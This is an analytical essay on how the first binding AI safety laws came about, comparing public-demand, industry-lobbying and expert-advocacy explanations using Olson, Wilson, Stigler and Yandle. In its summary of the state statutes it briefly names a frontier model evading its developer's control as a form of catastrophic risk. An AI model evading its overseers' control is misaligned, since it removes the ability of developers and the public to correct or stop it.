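# The political origins of AI safety regulation: consumer demand, industry lobbying or professional expertise

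## The first binding AI safety rules and three explanations of them

AI safety regulation is law meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, or escaping their developer's control. Before 2023 no government had such a law. By December 2026 China, the European Union, South Korea and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had each adopted one. The companies these laws regulate are few, rich and well connected, which raises the question of how the laws came about. Voters may have demanded them, the companies may have wanted them or shaped them to their liking, or a fairly small circle of experts and advocates may have written them and persuaded legislators to pass them.

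A binding AI safety rule is a legal duty, backed by penalties, that aims to reduce severe harm from advanced AI models. Voluntary commitments do not qualify, even when their wording resembles that of the laws. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and guard them against theft. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord in which they agreed to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

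The distinction between a voluntary promise and a legal duty is less sharp than it looks, though, because developers write much of what the law requires of them. In all three American states, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

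Most AI law concerns matters other than severe harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. As Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out, most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. Illinois, for example, regulated biometric data and AI in hiring well before it regulated catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act covers both safety and copyright, but its requirement that every provider of a general-purpose model keep a copyright policy has nothing to do with severe harm.

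### What the laws require

| Law and date of adoption | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services (July 2023) | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Lawful training data and control of content; security assessment and algorithm filing for services able to sway or mobilise the public | No fine of their own; penalties under existing cybersecurity, data and privacy laws, and suspension of the service | August 15, 2023 |
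| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (June 2024) | Providers of such models; the act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Test models, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
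| South Korea, AI Basic Act (December 2024) | For the safety duties, operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; run a system for handling incidents; report to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000), for defying a corrective order | January 22, 2026 |
| California, SB 53 (September 2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
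| New York, RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) | As in California | As in California on frameworks and model reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours; file a statement of ownership and contacts | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 (July 2026) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protection | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

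The Chinese measures are a borderline case under the definition. They mainly regulate what a chatbot may say to the public, and "security" in them includes political stability. They belong on the list because they were the first binding rules anywhere for generative AI, and because they require some providers to undergo a security assessment, which no American state does.

The three state laws are very similar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025, an archived copy of the Californian statute), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single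 incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harm spread across many small incidents, such as a chatbot giving slightly bad medical advice to a million people, whatever the total harm.

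All three laws set the same two thresholds for who must comply. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. A large frontier developer is a company that makes such models and whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model. Only large ones must also produce the framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and only they face fines.

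The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from then on developers must report incidents and publish a report with each new model. The duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois does not yet require it to have one. This gap should matter little in practice, since California already requires one.

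The state laws punish failure to disclose. The Illinois General Assembly set fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, skipped audits and breaches of a company's own framework, and only the state's attorney general may sue for them. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists almost the same violations for California, except skipped audits. None of the three laws lets a state forbid the release of a model because it is dangerous.

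The fine is also small, since a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that can face it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in Europe and about $20,000 in South Korea, where the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would fine anyone. People who ask who "won" a safety law are therefore asking about statutes that differ greatly in strength.

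### Federal law in the United States

Congress has passed no counterpart to these laws. In October 2026 Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) found no single, comprehensive federal statute on the use, development or deployment of AI, and there was still none by early December. The executive branch has acted instead. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine frontier models before release, and the September accord followed.

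The administration has put more effort into stopping the states. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 a White House framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these is a statute. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill covering much of the same ground as the state laws, is under revision. For now, developers' binding safety duties in the United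 States come from the states, and until January 1 from California alone.

### Why the laws are surprising

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made a well-known argument that laws like these should hardly ever pass. He argued that sharing an interest is not enough to make people act on it. Each person benefits from a common victory whether or not he helped to win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others, and that reason gets stronger as the group gets larger.

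Suppose a state has 20 million residents and five AI companies. A proposed safety rule would cost each company $2 million a year, or $10 million in all. It would lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 1.5 percentage points, saving an average of $15 million a year, or 75 cents per resident. The state as a whole would be $5 million a year better off with the rule.

Suppose a $1 million lobbying campaign is enough to defeat the rule. Any one of the companies would come out ahead by paying for the entire campaign. If the five companies split the cost, each pays $200,000, and they can easily see whether one has failed to pay. A resident who spends an hour writing to her state senator gives up time worth more than the 75 cents she would gain, and her one letter will hardly change the result. If other people write and win, she gets her 75 cents anyway. Every resident can reason this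 way, so few write, and the rule is defeated even though it was worth having.

Olson called a group like the companies "privileged", because at least one member gains enough to act alone, and a group like the residents "latent". The companies have a concentrated interest and the residents a dispersed one. Latent groups do organise sometimes, but Olson thought they needed either compulsion or a private reward for members, such as the insurance a union offers. A single wealthy donor can also fund a latent group's campaign, which matters a good deal for AI. The arithmetic assumes that every resident values the rule at 75 cents, but a donor who cares enough about AI catastrophe to spend a million dollars preventing it can pay on everyone's behalf.

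James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, thought the economic view of regulation left too much out, because Congress had by then passed laws on car safety and clean air against the wishes of very large industries. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted regulatory politics by whether a policy's benefits go to many people or few, and whether its costs fall on many or few.

| | Costs fall on many | Costs fall on few |
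|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to many** | Majoritarian politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
| **Benefits go to few** | Client politics | Interest-group politics |

In majoritarian politics, nobody has a special reason to organise, and a policy passes if most people come to think it worthwhile. Wilson's example was the Sherman Antitrust Act. Client politics produces quiet favours, such as a licensing rule that protects established barbers and costs each customer a few cents. In interest-group politics, two organised sides oppose each other, as unions and employers do over labour law. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest case under Olson's logic, because someone has to act for a public that is not organised, usually by making use of a scandal or a disaster. The standard example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s. Wilson called such a person a policy entrepreneur, meaning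 someone who invests time and reputation in getting a particular policy adopted.

AI safety law may not be a plain case of entrepreneurial politics, even though its benefit, a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, goes to everybody and its cost goes to a handful of companies. The cost may be too low to provoke much of a fight. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Some of the benefits may be concentrated too, since a yearly audit requirement creates paid work for people able to audit AI companies. A rule can also help the firms it binds if it burdens their rivals more, which would make it client politics. The text of the American state laws gives little support for this, since the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue and a start-up escapes most of them. Client politics still cannot be ruled out, because companies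 can gain from a law in other ways, for example by heading off a harsher one.

Wilson's categories also depend on how people perceive a bill's costs and benefits. Perceptions of AI changed a lot between 2023 and 2026, so the same bill could have started in one category and finished in another.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is public demand. People came to fear what advanced AI might do, and politicians who wanted their votes responded. If that is right, laws should follow rises in public concern or widely reported accidents, legislators should campaign on those laws, and those who vote against them should worry about the next election. Large majorities in opinion polls are weak evidence by themselves, because people can tell a pollster that AI needs regulating even if the issue won't affect their vote. The explanation depends on salience, meaning how much weight voters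 give an issue when they judge politicians.

The second explanation, industry lobbying, goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. This is usually called regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. There are two opposing versions of this explanation for AI. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", as the Daily Herald reported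 from the signing of SB 315. They could both be right, about different companies or at different times, but the two versions predict different behavior. Companies that wanted a moat should have promoted the laws early and sought terms that hurt smaller firms, while companies that wanted no rules should have fought the bills first and then trimmed the ones they could not stop.

The third explanation is professional expertise and organised advocacy. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and its remedy and who advise policymakers on it. According to this explanation, researchers and advocacy groups worried about AI catastrophe before most voters had thought about it, supplied the concepts and often the draft text, and found legislators willing to carry the bills. Evidence for it would include bills that came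 before public concern, technical wording that no voter would ask for (such as a threshold in training operations), and the same text appearing in several states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does describe a single core template in all three states, but this is ambiguous evidence because companies that operate nationwide also prefer identical rules. Experts and advocates also have their own interests in funding, influence and jobs, so their role needs the same scrutiny as that of the companies.

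The opening findings of SB 53 offer some support for each explanation. The legislature wrote that more information about frontier AI would benefit public trust, that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, and that an expert working group convened by the governor had recommended sound principles. But the drafters chose what to put on record, and they could have written all of this whichever explanation is true.

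### Four outcomes to explain

Explaining where a law came from is difficult partly because it involves several questions: why the law reached the agenda, why it passed when it did, why it contains the provisions it does, and why it survived. Each of these outcomes may have its own cause.

Many bills reach the agenda but do not pass, and whatever put them there is not always enough to make them law. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, requirements similar to those in the three state laws. He withdrew it in 2026 and plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

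The timing of these laws also needs explaining. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a less strict bill, twelve months later. Constant factors, such as the AI industry's general wealth or the public's general worry, cannot account for the difference. It must come from a change in the text, the politics, the technology, or the positions of the people with influence over the governor.

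New York rewrote its RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments repealed and replaced the original article, so the text that takes effect in January 2027 differs from the one the legislature passed in June 2025. Why there was a bill is therefore a separate question from who decided its requirements, and evidence that advocates got it passed, or that companies had a clause removed, would answer only one of them.

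Survival is the outcome with the least evidence so far, because the laws are so new. The state coalitions that passed them may not be able to defend them in Washington. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the vote had gone the other way, the state laws might never have come into force. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a related law that dealt mainly with discrimination, drew lawsuits from the AI company xAI and the Justice Department, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. Two months later Illinois enacted SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law regulating AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

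## The case that public demand drove the rules

Governor JB Pritzker may have signed SB 315 over that opposition because he expected voters to thank him for it.

Public interest theory is the academic version of this idea. It explains regulation as an effort to protect the public where markets fail to. Den Hertog's (1998) encyclopedia survey of theories of regulation discusses two market failures that fit frontier AI well: missing information and "external effects", which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. A company that pays for access to a model can test whether it writes decent code, but would need specialist testers to find out whether it would help a stranger culture a pathogen. The developer knows more, but has a reason to present what it knows favourably. A person who dies in an attack planned with the model may never have used it, so he could not have protected himself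 as a customer.

Courts can make a developer pay for harm after it happens. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether lawsuits after an accident work better than rules before it: who understands the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined injurers whose assets don't cover what they owe.

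Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and each year runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The damage averages $100 million a year, but the developer can't pay more than its $10 billion, so the risk costs it at most $10 million a year on average. A precaution that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society. The developer would lose money by taking it, but a law can require it to.

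But developers know far more about their models than any state agency does, and in Shavell's analysis that favours lawsuits over regulation. This knowledge gap may also be why the American states let developers write their own safety frameworks. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* shows that combining lawsuits and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. California's SB 53 added regulation but no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*.

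Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the existing law of accidents, contracts and crime can usually handle new technology, and that legislatures go through a cycle of wonder, fear and overreaction, as they did with the printing press. He partly supports the public-demand view, because he thinks public fear does produce laws. But he thinks these laws tend to be bad ones, which large companies then shape to their advantage.

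Public interest theory explains why a rule would be good for people, but not why a legislator would vote for it. The theory can explain a law only if voters notice the danger and politicians expect a reward for dealing with it. Hantke-Domas, in *The public interest theory of regulation*, even doubts that the theory exists as such, and finds that what its critics attacked resembles the ordinary welfare-economics case for regulation.

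The politicians talked as if they had such voters in mind. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) quotes similar statements from the RAISE Act's two sponsors. Assemblymember Alex Bores said that "we should be in charge of the future, not a handful of AI giants", and Senator Andrew Gounardes accused "big tech oligarchs" of putting profits ahead of safety. Pritzker warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", WTOP reported.

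Such statements and the opening findings of SB 53 are weak evidence about causes. In his statement, Wiener also credited "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" with crafting SB 1047, which fits poorly with the claim that public demand drove the bill.

### Buyers, bystanders and voters

"Consumer demand" is a confusing name for this explanation, because one person can have three stakes in AI. As a buyer, she wants a product that works, and can switch to another if it doesn't. As a bystander, she could die in a catastrophe even if she has never used a chatbot. As a voter, she can reward or punish politicians based on whether they protect her.

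SB 53 does little for consumers as buyers. Its main duties don't cover a chatbot whose bad advice costs one customer her savings. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, does require developers to publish some information a customer might want to know, such as the languages a model supports, its intended uses and the restrictions on using it. But reports of critical incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of them, but the summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so customers couldn't use it to choose between two models.

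The list of groups that backed the bill fits this reading. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) names more than fifty supporters, including trade unions, parents' groups, youth organisations, AI safety groups and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. It names no general consumer association, such as Consumer Reports. One would expect at least one to appear if buyers had been asking for the law, though an organisation can be absent simply because it is busy.

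A bystander has no contract with an AI developer and no purchase to withhold, so voting is one of the few ways she can affect what the developer does. The public-demand explanation therefore has to depend on bystanders acting as voters.

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and critic of SB 1047, is skeptical of even this link. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he doubted that the average American would trust AI companies more if they had to disclose how they reduce biological risks. SB 53 also doesn't address job losses or chatbots helping teenagers to kill themselves, which, according to the article, most people worry about.

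Voters rarely ask for particular provisions. Hardly anyone has an opinion on how often an airline should inspect its engines, but people would be furious with a government that let planes crash. Similarly, a voter who wants AI companies under control may give a politician credit for almost any law that seems to control them. Such vague demand could explain why a safety law exists, but it would leave the law's contents to whoever took part in drafting it.

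### How a dispersed interest can win

Olson's objection is that a resident who stands to gain 75 cents will not organise anything. The usual answer is that a politician can do the work instead and take the credit, which Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. A benefit too small to move any one resident can make a politician's career when 20 million residents share it. The sponsors of the RAISE Act claimed victory over "millions in lobbying" in the heading of their press release. Newsom called SB 53 "first-in-the-nation" in his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Before he signed it, Transformer suggested that the bill might raise his national profile if he ran for president in 2028. In the same article, Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, described the opposite incentive, saying that Newsom "needs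 money from the tech industry".

Policy entrepreneurs do better after a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a problem. At the signing of the Illinois bill, Representative Daniel Didech, who carried it in the House, cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had said was too dangerous to release. California and New York had acted the year before, with fewer such events to cite. Even in Illinois, the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the law as a safeguard "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats.

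Campaigners who have no disaster to cite in their own field can cite one from another. More than 20 technology and youth-safety groups wrote to Newsom that children would be safer today if social media had started out with guardrails like those in SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The comparison is loose, since SB 53 is about bioweapons and cyberattacks, but it could persuade a legislator who regretted not acting on social media.

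Journalists matter because politicians respond to voters only when they think voters are watching. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2021) therefore calls the media the feedback mechanism of democracy. Reporters want scoops regardless of how much each side spends on lobbying, so even a poor group can win coverage. Culpepper worries that the mechanism is failing as people stop following the same news.

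Finally, some groups have already solved Olson's problem for another purpose. A union collects dues to bargain over wages, and once it has an office and a lobbyist, supporting an AI bill takes little extra effort. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the state branch of the service workers' union SEIU both backed SB 53, as did Mothers Against Media Addiction. In New York, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that had campaigned for the RAISE Act, credited parents across the state with getting it "over the finish line". A campaigner's victory statement is poor evidence of what persuaded the legislature. If parents did persuade it, they acted out of a general distrust of technology companies, since the act mainly addresses weapons and automated crime.

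In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), the political scientist Gunnar Trumbull argues that Olson's followers misunderstand the problem diffuse groups face. These groups often win, and he thinks their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are legitimate and deserve more weight than the industry's. They win legislators over through what he calls "legitimacy coalitions", unlikely alliances of activists, regulators and parts of industry that share a story about the public interest, such as protection from harm. Trumbull uses this idea to explain why industry had less power over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States than people assume.

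A similar coalition backed SB 53, with unions, parents and safety groups alongside Anthropic. If Trumbull is right, a company's support does not show that it captured the bill. But a captured bill could have the same supporters. To tell the two apart, one would have to know whether the company accepted terms it would rather have avoided or only endorsed terms it liked.

### Unequal influence and quiet politics

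*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, gives the best-known reason to doubt that the public gets its way. Gilens and Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed federal policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002 with the wishes of middle-income people, high-income people and organised interest groups. They found that average citizens had a "minuscule, near-zero" effect on policy after controlling for the other two groups (quoted in Econlib, 2014). If AI safety works like those issues, a large majority in a poll explains almost nothing about why a rule passed.

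Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. So the public does not usually lose. But the reply leaves a problem for anyone who credits voters with AI safety laws, because when everybody wants the same thing it is hard to tell whose wishes counted, and the public may have got the result it wanted without causing it.

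The data were also federal, while the American AI laws come from states. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), found that state policies responded strongly to opinion on the specific issue but matched the majority's view only about half the time. They matched it more often on salient issues and in states with professional legislatures. California, New York and Illinois all have professional legislatures, so how well their AI laws match public opinion depends largely on how salient AI is.

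Culpepper's work also centres on salience. In his earlier book, *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate control, including hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, and managers largely got the rules they wanted. He attributed this more to managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference than to campaign donations. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, quote his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

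Some parts of AI safety law may attract public attention while others go largely unnoticed. Whether to restrain AI companies can make headlines, but the definition of a critical safety incident almost never will. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before the governor signed it, bringing it closer to California's law, although the sponsors won some stricter reporting terms. Culpepper would expect roughly this if voters cared that there was a law but stopped paying attention once the legislature had passed it.

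There are several replies to Culpepper. Morgan and Ibsen argue that people create salience, which would mean that a good campaign can draw public attention to an obscure issue. Culpepper accepts this only in part, since some subjects, such as immigration and income tax, hold voters' attention in most places without much help. Business can also lose when it is united. Mark Smith examined over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. Business is also often divided. Culpepper notes that when a British government made clear that it would impose reforms on the large banks, each bank began to look after its own interests. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while TechNet, a trade group, objected to the bill's audits.

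Quiet politics can also benefit groups other than businesses. Culpepper cites research on Danish unions that gained from private deals of the same kind. If voters paid little attention to the details of AI safety laws, whoever had expertise and access would win, and that could be an advocacy group as easily as a company.

### What should be true if voters drove the laws

If voters drove the laws, the first ones should have come in places where AI mattered most to voters, and each should have followed a rise in public concern. Wiener's office was already claiming "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in polls for SB 1047 on the day Newsom vetoed it, so public demand can explain why Newsom later signed SB 53 only if the issue had become more important to voters in between.

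The lopsided votes for the bills are consistent with legislators fearing the voters, but little-known, uncontroversial bills pass by the same margins. The California Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it. A unanimous vote also leaves no opponents to compare with the supporters. Stronger evidence would be that legislators in close races worked harder for the bills than those in safe seats.

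Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) that the resources on each side of a Washington lobbying fight had little relation to who won, according to a review from the Cato Institute. If public demand drove the rules, industry spending should fail to stop a safety bill that voters care about, and may even help its sponsors by giving them an opponent to campaign against. Spending should have more influence on the definitions and penalties, which voters do not see. If bills instead died whenever the companies fought them hard and passed once the companies relented, voters would have had little influence on the outcome.

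## The case that industry lobbying drove the rules

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. He blamed the company for a wave of state bills that he thought would damage start-ups. A year earlier, the industry had mostly lobbied against regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might", even though the bill covered only a narrow class of advanced models.

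Critics use the term "regulatory capture" for two kinds of lobbying. Sacks believes companies seek rules in order to burden their rivals, in which case the laws are probably stricter than the public needs. AI Now believes companies fight the rules and narrow the ones they can't stop, which would probably leave the laws too weak.

### Why a company might want to be regulated

A government can keep a company's competitors out by force, which the company can't do itself. Stigler built his argument in *The theory of economic regulation* on this power. He thought industries mainly seek four things from the state: cash, control over who enters the market, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. The problem with cash is that new firms would enter the industry to claim a share. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher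 prices. The industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to split it with every new refiner. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since 1938.

Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he still claimed too much. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five weaknesses of his article. His theory also had trouble explaining some familiar facts. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* recounts that regulators made electric utilities charge the same rate to customers next door to the grid and customers 500 miles away, and it is hard to see what the utilities gained from that.

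The economist Sam Peltzman offered a more general theory in 1976, in which a politician needs support from consumers as well as producers. Her support is M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. It falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. She raises the price until M_p + M_π·π′(p) = 0, the point where a further increase would lose her as much support from consumers as it gained from producers. At the price a monopolist would choose, π′(p) is zero, so a slight increase in price adds nothing to profit but still loses her support from consumers. She therefore sets the price below that level, and the industry earns less than it wanted.

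Peltzman's reasoning applies to AI safety if the laxity of the rule replaces the price a regulator sets. A politician who needs the support of both voters and AI companies would choose a rule that neither group would have written, and would make it stricter if voters began to care more about safety.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described another way to gain from regulation in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.05 per cent of it. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would lose an eighth and might close. If the large company then picked up half of the start-up's sales and kept half of that as profit, it would earn an extra $10 million and come out $5 million ahead.

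The costs of complying with a law often weigh more heavily on small firms than on large ones. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2022), Peltzman has pointed to drug approval, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators, and to the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the business. He was discussing rules that may do good overall.

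The effect of a law is poor evidence of who wanted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) brings together several studies of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. One found that it cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 per cent without cutting their sales, and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the burden. Another found that websites moved their business to large vendors that could afford to comply. The EU drafted the GDPR to protect people's rights. If a law can favour large companies by accident, a claim that they sought it needs evidence from before the vote.

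### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how laws that protect large companies from competition can pass, even though few politicians would openly vote for a law for that purpose. As a government economist in the late 1970s, Yandle had reviewed proposed federal rules and looked for ways to make them cheaper. He was surprised that people from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He compared this to support for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians an argument they can repeat in public, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal shops are shut.

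In the summer of 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI (Fortune, 2023). He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists and company chiefs who would profit from a protected cartel as the bootleggers. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued that large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with free open-source models.

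In Senate testimony in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Microsoft soon called for licensing too. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle accepted that Altman's motives might be altruistic but pointed out that a licensing system could let OpenAI help set the standards for everyone else.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI companies have reason to want protection from competition. The lead in AI had passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. R Street thinks that many safety advocates are sincere but that their campaigns give incumbents cover to raise their rivals' costs.

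All this establishes a motive, but it fits the American state laws badly because they contain almost nothing that would keep a competitor out. Altman had asked for a licence requirement, the strongest control over entry, but none of the three laws includes one. Because of the laws' revenue threshold, the start-up in the example above would pay little or nothing and stay in business, so the large company would gain nothing from the $5 million it paid.

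Stigler expected small firms to do well out of regulation, since they have more weight in politics than in the market. When the government shared out the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 per cent. So favourable treatment of small firms does not prove that an industry had no hand in a law. But the oil quotas were a benefit, and large refiners could give up part of it and still come out ahead, whereas a company trying to raise its rivals' costs gains nothing if the rivals are exempt.

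Perhaps the rivals put at a disadvantage are other large companies. A developer that already has a safety team and a published framework would pay less to comply with SB 53 than one starting from nothing. But a difference of, say, $10 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, too little to decide who wins the market.

Yandle's theory is also easy to apply after the fact, since most laws have some supporters who believe in them and others who gain from them. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that voters do not appear in his original article. This matters because a moral argument is useful to a politician only if she thinks somebody is listening to it. If voters did care about AI safety, the Baptists might have won without help from the bootleggers.

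### What each claim predicts

| | Leading companies sought rules to burden rivals | Companies resisted the rules and cut them down |
|---|---|---|
| Who lobbies for the bill | The largest developers, from the first draft | Groups outside the industry; companies come round late or never |
| Who lobbies against it | Start-ups, their investors, and developers of open models | The largest developers and their trade associations |
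| Treatment of small firms | Covered, at a cost that weighs on them more | Exempt, because the bill's supporters want fewer opponents |
| Amendments that companies seek | Licences, mandatory tests and other fixed costs | Fewer duties, narrower definitions, smaller penalties |
| After the law passes | Defend it, or ask for an equally strict federal law | Ask for a weaker federal law that would override it |

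An endorsement such as Anthropic's of SB 53 fits Sacks's account if the company supported the strictest draft and opposed cuts to it. It fits the other account if the company endorsed the bill only after legislators had removed what it disliked.

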